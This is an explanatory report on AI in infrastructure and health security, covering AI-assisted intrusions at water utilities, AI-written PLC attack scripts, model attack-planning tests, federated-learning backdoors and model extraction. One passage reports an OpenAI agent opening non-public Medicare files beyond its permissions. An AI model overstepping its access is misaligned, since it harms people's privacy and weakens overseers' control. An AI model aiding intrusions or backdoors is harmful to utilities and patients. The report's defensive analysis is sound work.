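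The clearest harm to people has come from ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays. In June 2024 the criminal gang Qilin attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several London hospitals. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 operations and other procedures. Staff could no longer match blood quickly, so they had to use scarce supplies of type O, which is safe for most patients. King's College Hospital later investigated the unexpected death of a patient during the attack and found that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors. Public accounts are much less clear about how the gang got in.

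Hospitals and investigators have rarely established a link between a cyberattack and a patient's death. In 2020, attackers used a known flaw in remote-access software to infect a hospital in Düsseldorf with ransomware. An ambulance had to take a woman to another city, and she died, but prosecutors could not show that the delay had caused her death.

These cases support the practitioners who would secure the points of access first. In Aliquippa, a new password or a firewall would probably have prevented the intrusion. Containment also worked, because crews in Ukraine and Pennsylvania could run the equipment by hand. The cases are weak evidence about attacks on models, because AI had little or no control over the equipment.

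### How an intruder used AI at a Monterrey water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder compromised several Mexican government organisations, including the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the intruder's files and asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to help with those concerning the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of these files, mostly malicious scripts that AI had written.

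The intruder used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work, from planning to writing and repairing the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data and produce reports in Spanish. In January, after getting into the utility's office network, the intruder asked Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that passes data between the office network and the operational technology (OT), identified it as a promising target and looked for a way in. It tried to get past the server's password but failed. Dragos found no sign that the intruder had breached the OT network.

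The intruder had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment and little knowledge of it. Someone who had never worked with control systems might easily have missed the server that mattered among the hundreds an office network can contain. According to Dragos, Claude identified it within hours of getting access to the network, considerably faster than this is usually done by hand. Claude also wrote a 17,000-line collection of tools and kept revising it as parts failed, which reduced days or weeks of work to hours.

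The techniques were already public. Dragos saw no new way of attacking industrial equipment and says it has not observed AI autonomously disrupting infrastructure in real intrusions. This makes the account more credible, because Dragos sells industrial monitoring and would gain more from a frightening story. The claims about speed are less well supported, because they compare Claude with typical human intruders and nobody measured how long a person would have taken on the same network.

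OpenAI told Infosecurity Magazine (*OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*) that it had banned the accounts involved. It said the intruder had used GPT-4.1 to analyse and summarise material from the compromised systems, and that the same kind of analysis can support legitimate security work. AI companies have difficulty telling these uses apart, because a request to summarise a list of servers looks much the same whether it comes from an intruder or from the utility's own staff. Banning accounts also doesn't prevent misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

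### What is known about the July 2026 water attacks

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers struck control equipment at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026) describes the effects four cities reported. Braham's treatment plant stopped, and the city asked residents to use as little water as possible until the plant restarted. Plymouth lost communications with two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations but ran them manually. South St. Paul and Maple Plain lost some automated controls but maintained their services. The state classes the names of the other affected systems as nonpublic, according to SecureWorld's *Coordinated Cyberattack Taps into Minnesota's Water Systems* (2026), so outsiders can't judge how severe the effects were there.

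The attacks extended beyond Minnesota. The FBI and EPA said in a 30 July alert, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), that utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since 27 July. The attackers had reached PLCs that were open to the internet and locked the utilities out of them. The effects included flooding and a loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. At least one organisation also found altered control programs at several sites. This is more worrying because a plant that regains access to an altered controller may still be running the attacker's instructions.

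The US cybersecurity agency CISA later said that more than 100 water systems were targeted in July, and TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* reports that some communities had to boil their water. The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, so about one in 500 was targeted, and not every targeted system was disrupted. Most affected utilities kept running by switching to manual control, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*.

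US intelligence agencies considered Iran the likely culprit in the Minnesota attack, according to several officials cited in the Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Tenable suspected CyberAv3ngers in particular, partly because the group has repeatedly targeted small utilities. Other attackers could also target small utilities, since anyone can look for exposed controllers. Minnesota's IT agency said the incidents were similar in timing, access and type of target, but it could not tell whether one group was behind them all. In late November, NPR's *The U.S. government is investigating Iranian ties to as many as 50* (2026) still described Iran's role as something that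 officials and experts believed.

It is less clear that AI had any part in the attacks. The FBI and EPA alert does not mention AI, and Minnesota has withheld the technical details. The intruders may have used AI to find the devices or write scripts, but they didn't need to. Groups linked to Iran had been breaking into exposed controllers since at least 2023, before AI tools were much help with such work.

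Two other cases from the second half of 2026 are less well documented. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) cites a *Telegraph* report that Iran-backed hackers broke into a British power plant and caused a four-day shutdown. The intrusion did not affect the wider power supply, and the type of plant is not public. NPR reports that US officials suspect intruders compromised up to 50 commercial ships and, in some cases, reached the equipment that controls physical processes. One official said the intruders could have affected propulsion and steering but gave no example of this happening.

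### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

The strongest official statement about AI is *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), published on 19 August by the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA. The five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts against a widely used family of Siemens controllers. The scripts exploit known weaknesses, are disguised as ordinary monitoring software, and can read and change a controller's data and program. The agencies judged that the attackers were studying particular facilities, testing their tools and preparing to disrupt equipment later. The advisory does not name the group or the AI model, and it describes possible physical effects without reporting that any had occurred.

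This warning and the July attacks on water systems both involved PLCs, but the FBI had seen the July attacks only on controllers made by Rockwell Automation, which did not make the device targeted by the AI-generated script. Some news coverage conflated the two cases. Sabin, for example, wrote that the script targeted a device that had played a key role in the attacks on water systems.

The targets listed in the Siemens advisory include safety controllers, which are supposed to shut a process down when the main controller fails or gives a dangerous command. Containment relies on the two controllers being independent, and an intruder who altered both could remove that independence. Investigators saw something close to this in a separate campaign that US agencies attribute to Iranian-affiliated attackers. The attackers disabled shutdown and alarm logic and changed the data on operators' screens,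 The Hacker News reports. The false data deceived people, and no AI model was involved.

The agencies say that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to write working tools for attacks on industrial equipment. They give no measurements, but even a modest saving could matter to a group that attacks many small targets. Suppose a group has 1,000 hours, needs 50 per utility and succeeds at one in ten. It can attempt 20 utilities and should get into about two. If AI cuts the work to 5 hours per utility, the group can attempt 200 and should get into about 20, even though each attempt is no more likely to succeed. Faster tools don't help the group break into controllers it can't reach from the internet.

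### How well models can plan an attack

The cybersecurity company Frenos tested ten AI models on planning attacks against industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment. The researchers gave each model information about possible targets and an objective, and the model had to work out the steps in between. They ran nearly 17,000 tests in all, of which 2,520 asked for a complete attack plan. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports these results:

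| Models | Attempts that produced a successful plan |
|---|---|
| The three best | About 90% |
| Three others that Frenos considered frontier models | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

If the researchers divided the 2,520 attempts equally, each model had about 250, enough to show that the differences are not due to chance. Their causes are harder to determine. Frenos did not name the models, so nobody else can repeat the test on the same ones or compare the results with the models' other abilities. The published rates also do not separate refusals from failures, so a low score could mean that a model refused to help. This matters because an attacker may find a way around a refusal, but not around a model's lack of understanding of the equipment.

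Frenos is also a security vendor and has an interest in utilities taking the threat seriously. However, its co-founder Harry Thomas said the researchers had guided the models with a fairly simple set-up and that more sophisticated tools could have improved their results.

The main limit is that the models only made plans, which nobody carried out on a working plant. A logically sound plan can still fail because the utility has changed a password, the drawings are out of date or a relief valve opens. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, reports a separate test in which Claude could help develop attack strategies against PLCs that water utilities use. This adds some support for the view that models can help attack industrial targets, though it was also a test rather than a real attack.

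Damaging an industrial plant takes knowledge of its process as well as access, and Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) treats that knowledge as the main remaining barrier. An intruder who closes a valve at random may only trip a protective system, while lasting damage might require knowing which pumps depend on that valve and how long they can run without water. The security company Kaspersky fears that this barrier will weaken as industrial firms put their engineering problems to public AI models. That is speculative because it depends on AI companies training on those conversations and on later models revealing what they learned. The Frenos results are a more immediate concern because the researchers gave the models information about the targets, and several models used it well. An intruder who had stolen a utility's manuals and network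 diagrams could give them to a model in the same way.

In any case, the July attackers caused trouble without much knowledge of this kind, because locking a town out of its own controller doesn't require understanding water treatment.

### An intrusion with no malicious operator

An OpenAI agent opened non-public files in a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, with no malicious operator behind it. An AI agent with an ordinary task may exceed its permissions because the extra access looks useful for finishing the task. The usual threat model, which starts with an attacker who wants money, influence or revenge, does not cover this case.

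A portal that checks every request for a file against the user's permissions will block an overeager agent or a thief, whatever the motive. The threat of prosecution deters some human intruders but not agents, and a company that monitors its systems for signs of malice might overlook an agent that shows none. Opening a file harms privacy but doesn't by itself injure anyone. The same behaviour would be more dangerous in a hospital system where the agent could also change a prescription or a scan order.

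### What defenders can do with AI, and what small utilities can afford

A model that helps an intruder understand an unfamiliar network can also help a utility's new employee list the network's devices, find the ones that can be reached from the internet and understand how a security bulletin applies to the equipment on site. The utility has an advantage because its staff can give the model complete and current information, which an intruder has to steal or guess.

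AI can also watch for intruders. In OT traffic, the same computers usually exchange the same kinds of message every day, so a script posing as a monitoring tool can still stand out if it connects from the wrong computer or changes a controller in the middle of the night. The five agencies recommend looking for these signs. Simple rules can do much of this monitoring without machine learning.

AI can find flaws faster, but it doesn't remove the delays in patching industrial equipment, and searching that equipment for flaws carries its own risk. The equipment may react badly even to unexpected network traffic, so even a failed attack could disrupt a service, as Sabin notes. A defender's automatic scan could do the same. Unlike attackers, the people who run these systems have to worry about breaking many of them while testing a tool.

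Small utilities have the most trouble taking advantage of AI. A better detector is of limited use in a town where nobody will read its warning until after the weekend. John Watters, the head of the security company iCounter, told SC Media that a typical small utility has one IT person, who looks after everything from email to the PLCs in the treatment plant. Watters sells security services, but Michigan Public's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks on its water* (2026) also reports that local water plants and healthcare facilities often lack the money and expertise to install patches.

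The most urgent repairs don't require AI. The FBI and EPA told utilities to take their PLCs off the public internet, set strong passwords, lock the controllers with their key switches, and practise running the plant by hand. These steps are cheap compared with a new control system, but they aren't free. For example, once a remote pump is off the public internet, the town has to either buy a secure gateway so a technician can adjust it from home or pay for the technician to drive there.

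Shared help could reduce the cost. The FBI and EPA noticed that several victims had similar network designs from outside contractors, which may have let the attackers repeat one successful attack many times. But a contractor who corrects a standard design can also protect dozens of towns that have no security staff. The American Water Works Association (AWWA, 2026) has asked Congress to keep investing in utilities' cybersecurity. Sabin reports that the White House, AI companies and a new foundation backed by Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute have started schemes to provide resources or lower costs. These schemes are too new to judge, and free AI tools will help only if they come with someone who has the time and authority to go to the pumping station and change the equipment.

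## Does protecting patient, driver and customer data weaken security?

Privacy and security usually support each other. An intruder can't steal records that a hospital has deleted, and encryption protects patients from both thieves and curious staff. The two can conflict when developers make a model robust, when hospitals hide their contributions to a shared model, or when operators record what happens on their systems.

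### Robust models can reveal more about their training data

In a simple membership inference attack, the attacker submits a record to the model and guesses that it was in the training data if the model's confidence exceeds some threshold. To choose the threshold, the attacker can train "shadow models" on similar data, since they know which records those models have seen. Half of all coin tosses would also be right, so researchers often report how far an attack improves on guessing:

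advantage = 2 × (accuracy − 0.5)

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested six defences against adversarial examples and found that all six made membership inference easier. On CIFAR-10, the attack was right 57.43% of the time against an ordinary model and 75.67% against an adversarially trained one, so its advantage over random guessing rose from about 15% to 51%. In the worst case, on a collection of face photographs, the advantage grew 4.5 times.

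Adversarial training teaches a model to resist changes to its training images, but this resistance carries over only partly to new images. The robust CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 96% of attacked training images but only 47% of attacked new ones. Suppose an attacker alters an image, guesses that it was in the training set if the model still classifies it correctly, and otherwise guesses that it was not. The attacker will be right about 96% of training images and 53% of new ones, or about 75% on average.

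That average assumes that half the records tested were in the training data. If a hospital trained a model on the records of 1,000 of its 100,000 patients, the same attack would correctly identify about 960 of them but wrongly flag about 46,000 others. Only 2% of the people flagged would have been in the training data. The attack is more dangerous for people the attacker already suspects are in the data, and for people whose records are so unusual that the model has largely memorised them.

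Robustness doesn't always reduce privacy. Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, proved for a simple kind of data that adversarial training can make membership inference easier or harder, depending on the size of the permitted change to each input and the number of training records. Experiments on CIFAR-10 supported this. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a broad trade-off between robustness and privacy that also affects certified defences, which seems too general given Hayes's results.

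More recent research concerns model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model to reconstruct what its training images looked like. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* examines three defences for face-recognition models and finds that they improved privacy by reducing robustness. Each one-percentage-point cut in the share of recognisable reconstructions reduced robust accuracy by between 0.31 and 5.4 points, depending on the strength of the attack. The researchers then reversed adversarial training, rewarding a model for relying on patterns that people can't see. Successful reconstructions fell from 84% to 6.5%, which is good evidence that the link between privacy and robustness is causal.

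Some other defences may have seemed to avoid this cost only because they were tested against weak attacks. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) changed the attack's loss function and made it take larger steps, which raised its success rate against one defence, NegLS, from 10.5% to 69.2%. Privacy and robustness were more closely linked under the stronger attacks, and Smith and colleagues leave open whether any practical defence can avoid the trade-off. The same three researchers produced both studies, so independent confirmation would help.

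These attackers also had full access to the model and many other face images. In face recognition, each category is one person, so a typical image of the category reveals that person's face. A model that reads medical scans uses diagnoses shared by many patients as its categories, so the same attack might produce only a generic tumour.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Write M for the training procedure, which includes some randomness, D and D′ for two sets of training data that differ in one record, and S for any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S:

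P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

Here e is about 2.718, and δ is a very small allowance for failure, ignored below. The privacy parameter ε is often called the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. One record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 3,000 at ε = 8.

An attacker who starts with even odds that a patient's record was in the data can be right at most 73% of the time if ε is 1. At ε = 8, the limit is 99.97%. Actual attacks are usually much less accurate than these limits allow.

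Developers normally achieve this guarantee by changing how the model learns. At each training step, the program works out how each record would adjust the model, shrinks any adjustment above a fixed size, then sums all the adjustments and adds random noise.

### The same limit applies to poisoned records

A training procedure that can't depend much on one patient can't depend much on one false record either. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, applied the guarantee once for each poisoned record. If an attacker changes k records, the probability of any outcome can grow by a factor of at most:

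e^(kε)

Suppose a model trained on clean data would miss a certain tumour with a probability of 0.1%. At ε = 1, an attacker who poisons three records can raise this to no more than about 2%. With seven records, the limit exceeds 100%, so the guarantee is useless. At ε = 8, the limit exceeds 100% with a single poisoned record.

Differential privacy appears to resist poisoning better in practice than the theory guarantees. Ma and colleagues' attacks fell short of what the theory permits, though they succeeded when they poisoned enough records. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) gives a plausible reason: poisoned records tend to produce unusually large adjustments to the model in unusual directions, so the limit on adjustment size and the added noise both weaken their effect.

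Poisoning can also be an attack on privacy. *Truth Serum* (2022) describes how false records in the training data can make a model leak more about the genuine ones, and notes that differential privacy protects people's data even when the training data is poisoned.

According to *DeMem* (2024), differential privacy can significantly weaken a model's robustness to adversarial examples, because it does the most damage to ordinary records that pose little privacy risk but help the model resist attacks. *DeMem* proposes protecting mainly the records that the model is most likely to memorise. This may balance privacy and robustness better, but it gives up the guarantee that every record is protected equally.

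The US Food and Drug Administration recommends both adversarial training and differential privacy for AI in medical devices, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*. A manufacturer that adopts both should test them together, since each can undo some of the other's benefit.

### The cost in diagnostic accuracy

In *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2024) trained models with different privacy budgets on three collections of medical images. In the table, 100 is a perfect score. For the first two collections, 0 means the model did no better than chance. For the third, it means the model's outline of the tumour didn't overlap with the real one.

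| Privacy budget (ε) | 1.3 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images | 10,015 skin photographs | Liver tumours in 131 CT scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0 | 15.6 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 68.8 | 37.5 | 3.0 |
| A billion or more | 70.8 | 52.0 | 29.7 |
| No differential privacy | 71.8 | 51.7 | 28.4 |

The model trained on the large collection lost little performance, while strict privacy protection ruined the tumour model. This is a serious problem for rare diseases, where patients are easiest to identify and data are scarcest.

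In the test that Ziller and colleagues consider realistic, the attacker reconstructed every image when the model was trained without differential privacy and none when it was trained with it, even at a privacy budget of one billion. A budget that large gives no meaningful formal guarantee, since the bound it sets is e to the power of a billion. Ziller and colleagues conclude that it is negligent to train on sensitive data without any differential privacy.

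That is a reasonable argument against using no differential privacy, but such a large budget does not provably protect against membership inference or poisoning. The team's preprint, *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (Ziller, Mueller and colleagues, 2023), also warns that future attacks may do better. Smith and colleagues' results on faces show how quickly a stronger attack can change the estimated risk. The guarantee also applies to each image, not each patient, so a patient who contributed several images has less protection.

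*Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found a similar range. Models often remained clinically acceptable at a privacy budget of about 10 but lost substantial accuracy at about 1. Few of the studies checked whether accuracy fell more for some groups of patients than others, and several of those that did found wider gaps between groups. An earlier study of clinical images, *Private, fair and accurate* (2023), largely did not find greater discrimination by age, sex or other illnesses.

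Privacy protection reduces a model's performance less if the model has already been trained on similar data. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) used 591,884 chest X-rays to measure how reliably models ranked patients with a condition above those without it, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. A privacy budget of 1 or less lowered the score by 17.8 points if the model had first been trained on everyday photographs, and by 5.1 points if it had first been trained on other chest X-rays.

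The guarantee didn't cover the patients who supplied those other X-rays. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues made the first stage private too, the average score at the strictest privacy budget fell from 82.1 to 77.2, still well above the 66.8 for models that started from photographs.

Security software can lose accuracy in the same way. *FedMamba-IoMT* reports that the accuracy of an intrusion detector for medical devices fell by only 0.95% to 1.74% at a budget of 3. But as the budget shrank, a score that weights rare and common attacks equally fell faster than accuracy. Rare attacks contribute few training examples, so the noise hides them more easily. A hospital that looks only at overall accuracy could miss this loss.

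### Training together without sharing records

Hospitals can train a joint model without pooling their patients' records, a method called federated learning:

1. A central server sends the current model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own records and works out how the weights should change.
3. The hospitals send these changes, called updates, to the server.
4. The server averages the updates, applies them to the model and starts the next round.

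Updates can still reveal patients' images. In Ziller and colleagues' tests, the realistic attacker was a dishonest server that chose the model's design and settings to extract images from the updates. Secure aggregation prevents the server from reading any single update. In a widely used version, which Bonawitz and colleagues published in 2017, each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number. One participant adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it, so the numbers cancel when the server adds up the updates.

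| Hospital | True update | Secret numbers | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +10, +5 | 17 |
| B | 3 | −10, +7 | 0 |
| C | 4 | −5, −7 | −8 |
| Total | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The server can calculate that the average update is 3 but not what any hospital sent. *Federated learning for privacy-preserving ophthalmic artificial intelligence* recommends the technique as a practical baseline for eye-care models, where the coordinator is often a university or a cloud company.

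Suppose that an intruder at hospital C replaces its update of 4 with 40. The server receives 17, 0 and 28, and the average jumps to 15. If the server could see the true updates (2, 3 and 40), it could notice that 40 is unusual or use the median instead. With the secret numbers added, it can't tell that 28 comes from the altered update.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in 2020 that one participant could plant a backdoor in a shared model in a single training round by enlarging its update. They also noted that secure aggregation prevents anyone from checking which participant did it.

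### Finding a poisoned update without reading it

One remedy is to require a zero-knowledge proof from each hospital, which shows cryptographically that its update is small without revealing anything else about it. If the limit is 5, hospital C can't submit 40 and can raise the average from 3 to at most 3.33. The proofs take extra computation, though, and an attacker can still poison the model gradually by staying below the limit for many rounds. Differential privacy also limits the size of updates, but a compromised hospital could ignore that limit unless it has to prove that it complied.

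The server could also combine updates in small groups and compare the results. With 30 hospitals in ten groups of three, one attacker can spoil only one group's total, and the median of the ten barely moves, but attackers in five of the groups could control the median. Smaller groups provide less privacy, because two hospitals that work together can subtract their own updates from their group's total and read the third hospital's. As with filters for poisoned records, a strict check could exclude honest but unusual data, such as a children's hospital's updates.

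Testing the combined model on trusted cases before anyone uses it takes few resources and catches general damage, but it probably won't reveal a backdoor. A protected area of a processor could also inspect each update and release only the total, but then everyone has to trust the chip, and researchers have repeatedly broken such protections.

Ziller and colleagues suggest combining federated learning, secure aggregation and differential privacy, which is a sensible design for protecting patients. To protect the model too, the hospitals would need to add at least one of these checks on poisoned updates. The combination doesn't always reduce accuracy much. *Safeguarding biomedical AI* cites a federated breast-cancer model that reached 96.1% accuracy with a privacy budget of about 1.9, against 96.0% for an ordinary model. That result depended on balanced data, and accuracy fell by 5% to 10%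 on harder datasets.

### Records that help investigators and expose people

Hospitals log which staff member opened which patient's record. At Memorial Healthcare System in Florida, someone used a former employee's login every day for a year undetected, affecting 80,000 people. The hospital group paid $5.5 million in 2017 to settle the case, and the US health department faulted it for failing to review its logs. But these logs are sensitive, since an entry showing that a cancer clinic opened someone's file suggests a diagnosis. If a hospital also logs what its language models read, so that investigators can find hidden instructions, the log will contain whole referral letters.

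A vehicle's camera footage may be the only lasting evidence of an attack with a sticker or a laser. It also shows drivers' homes, and passers-by who never agreed to be filmed. Reuters reported in 2023 that Tesla employees had shared recordings from customers' cars with one another, including embarrassing ones.

A smart meter that reports every half hour produces 17,520 readings a year. These can help a utility detect electricity theft or false demand data, but they also suggest when people sleep and when their home is empty. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), a US appeals court ruled that the city's collection of readings every 15 minutes was a search under the Constitution. It allowed the collection because the city had a legitimate purpose and was not using the data to prosecute anyone.

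### What GDPR and HIPAA require

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) set many of the limits on such records.

| | GDPR | HIPAA |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Most organisations that handle personal data, including carmakers and utilities | Most healthcare providers, health insurers, and contractors that handle patient data for them |
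| Limits on data | Collect only what a stated purpose requires and keep it no longer than necessary | Use or share the minimum necessary, with exceptions such as treatment |
| Security | Take measures suited to the risk, such as encryption | Protect electronic health data, and record and examine activity in the systems that hold them |
| Data outside the rules | Anonymous data, which nobody can reasonably link to a person | Data without 18 listed kinds of identifier, or whose risk an expert judges to be very small |

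HIPAA requires some security monitoring, and the GDPR's preamble accepts network security as a legitimate reason to process personal data if the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. A utility could probably justify keeping login records for its controllers, but would find it harder to justify keeping every household's meter readings indefinitely in case they prove useful.

Removing names may not make medical data anonymous. Ziller and colleagues note that someone can recover the outline of a patient's face from a head MRI and match it to public photographs.

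The model itself may also count as personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of anyone extracting those data is insignificant. It listed membership inference and model inversion among the attacks to test for. A developer who makes a model more robust should repeat those tests, because the earlier results may no longer hold.

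### Designs that serve both aims

Hospitals can replace names in their monitoring logs with codes and have a separate office keep the key. Software can still detect an account that opens 500 files overnight, and an investigator can then ask for the names behind those entries. This works less well for catching staff who look up their neighbours, because that requires comparing real addresses. The hospital could run that comparison inside the protected system and release only the alert.

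A car can record continuously but overwrite the footage after a few minutes unless something triggers a save, such as hard braking or a disagreement between sensors. Blurring faces and number plates protects people when engineers use the clips for routine work. But investigators need an unaltered copy, because blurring changes the pixels the model saw and could erase a projected image that made the car brake. The carmaker can encrypt that copy and require two people to approve its release. An attack that hides a stop sign may not trigger a save, so this design loses some evidence.

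Utilities can use secure aggregation to add up a neighbourhood's meter readings without seeing any individual household's reading. If the local supply cable delivered 500 kWh and normal losses are 20 kWh, the total should be about 480 kWh. A total of 430 kWh would justify asking for detailed readings from those homes for a limited time. The check would miss an attacker who lowered one home's reading and raised another's by the same amount.

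Operators also have to decide how long to keep their records. The intruders who cut power in Ukraine in 2015 had entered the office networks months earlier, so a company that deleted all its logs after 30 days would have lost the records of how the attack began. A utility could keep connection logs for a year or more, because they show which computer contacted which controller but reveal little about customers. It could delete household readings once the time for disputing the bills has passed.

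## Does keeping models and code secret make them safer?

Most companies that sell medical or driving AI keep its code, weights and training data secret, along with much of what they know about its failures. They do this partly because a model can cost millions to train, and a rival could copy it without that expense. Secrecy also helps security, because an attacker without the weights can't carry out a white-box attack.

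One argument for openness is that the people who depend on these systems can check them. A hospital that can't examine a scan reader has to take the maker's word for what it contains and how it fails. Outsiders also find faults that makers miss, such as the one that led to the Jeep recall. But public code helps only if someone reads it. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in open encryption software that much of the internet relied on, went unreported for two years, until 2014.

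### The NHS closes its code

AI can now do much of that reading, for attackers as well as defenders. On 29 April 2026 NHS England told its teams to make their public code repositories private by default by 11 May. According to the charity Patient Safety Learning, researchers with access to Anthropic's Mythos model had told NHS England that the model could find flaws in open-source software used across the health service. In internal guidance quoted in mHealthSpot's *NHS closes hundreds of open source repositories over AI security fears*, NHS England warned that repositories also reveal design decisions and configuration details. The closure was a precaution, and OECD's *NHS England Restricts Open-Source Code Access Over AI Vulnerability Fears* (2026) records no actual harm.

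Vlad-Stefan Harbuz, one of the researchers who had found the flaws, said that restricting access "will not improve security". Two weeks later the Government Digital Service, which sets standards for public-sector software, published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. It advises departments to keep code open by default. Publishing code doesn't create a flaw, and attackers can also find flaws by probing a running service or analysing the compiled program. Closing a repository may not help much once people have copied it.

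Code can also stay private for longer than intended. In *NHS Goes To War Against Open Source* (2026), Terence Eden, who promoted open source inside the UK government for years, quotes a leaked message suggesting that NHS England meant to keep code private only until it was "on top of that risk". The Government Digital Service warns that private code tends to fall below the standard needed for publication, which makes it harder to reopen.

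The guidance allows exceptions. A team that wants to close its code should state who the attacker is, what publication would add and how harm could realistically follow, then review the decision periodically. Passwords, internal network addresses and security thresholds should always stay out of public code.

This seems a better policy than blanket closure, but it relies on the judgement that source code helps attackers only "modestly", and the guidance acknowledges that AI may increase the effect. It also relies on teams being able to fix flaws quickly. The argument for secrecy is stronger for an infusion pump or PLC that its operator can patch only once a year, because a published flaw could stay open for months.

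Publishing a model's weights helps defenders less than publishing code does. A developer can usually correct a bug that an outsider finds in a program, but there may be no reliable correction for an adversarial example that an outsider finds using the weights.

### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker may be able to copy a model without stealing its weights. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr and colleagues (2016) recovered some models on Amazon's and BigML's online services from the models' answers alone.

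The simplest case is logistic regression. Suppose a service estimates a patient's risk of stroke from 20 measurements, x₁ to x₂₀. It multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant b and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1/(1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ + b))

Anyone who knows p can undo the last step:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ + b

The attacker chooses the measurements and the service returns p, so the only unknowns are the 20 weights and b. Each query gives one linear equation in these 21 unknowns, so 21 queries are enough if no equation can be derived from the others. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that even random inputs will very probably meet this condition.

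The arithmetic is easiest if the service accepts zeros. Suppose the attacker sets every measurement to 0 and gets a probability of 0.1192. Then b is −2. If changing the first measurement to 1 raises the probability to 0.2689, the total is −1, so w₁ is 1. Nineteen more queries, one for each remaining measurement, reveal the other weights.

Tramèr and colleagues called restricting the output the most obvious countermeasure, but rounding the answers does little to protect this model. With answers rounded to 12% and 27%, the attacker would calculate w₁ as 0.998. A service that returns only "high risk" or "low risk" is harder to copy because the attacker has to train a substitute on those labels. This can take up to 100 times as many queries, according to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017), but for this model that would still be only about 2,100.

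A large model is much harder to copy exactly because it may have billions of weights, its equations aren't linear, and different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour. A language model also usually returns words rather than exact probabilities. Partial theft is still possible. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20, using numerical details that the service returned with its text.

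Most thieves would be satisfied with a model of their own trained on the original's answers. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Gong and Li, 2025) calls this functionality extraction and treats it separately from attempts to extract training data or a service's hidden instructions. Such a copy is reliable only on the kinds of question the thief asked, so one trained on answers about chest X-rays would do poorly on mammograms.

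### What the defences cost

Zhao and colleagues find critical limitations in current defences and call for methods that balance security with usefulness. Each common defence disadvantages honest users or testers.

| Defence | How it works | Cost to legitimate users and testers |
|---|---|---|
| Query limits | The service caps the number of questions per account | A hospital can't run 10,000 old scans through the model before buying it |
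| Coarser answers | The service returns a label without a probability | A doctor can't tell a 51% finding from a 99% one |
| Encrypted weights | Nobody can read the model file without a key | Outside testers can't inspect the weights, and losing the key can disable the product |
| Protected hardware | A sealed part of the processor decrypts and runs the model | The model needs particular chips and may run more slowly, and its operator can't see inside |
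| Watermarks | The owner trains the model to give odd answers to a few secret inputs, so that a copy will betray itself | The odd answers are deliberate errors |

Query limits can hinder honest testers more than thieves, who can spread their queries over many accounts. A company can avoid much of this harm by giving vetted testers a higher limit and access to the model's full probabilities. Encryption and protected hardware guard the model file but not the model's answers, so they don't prevent the attack on the stroke model.

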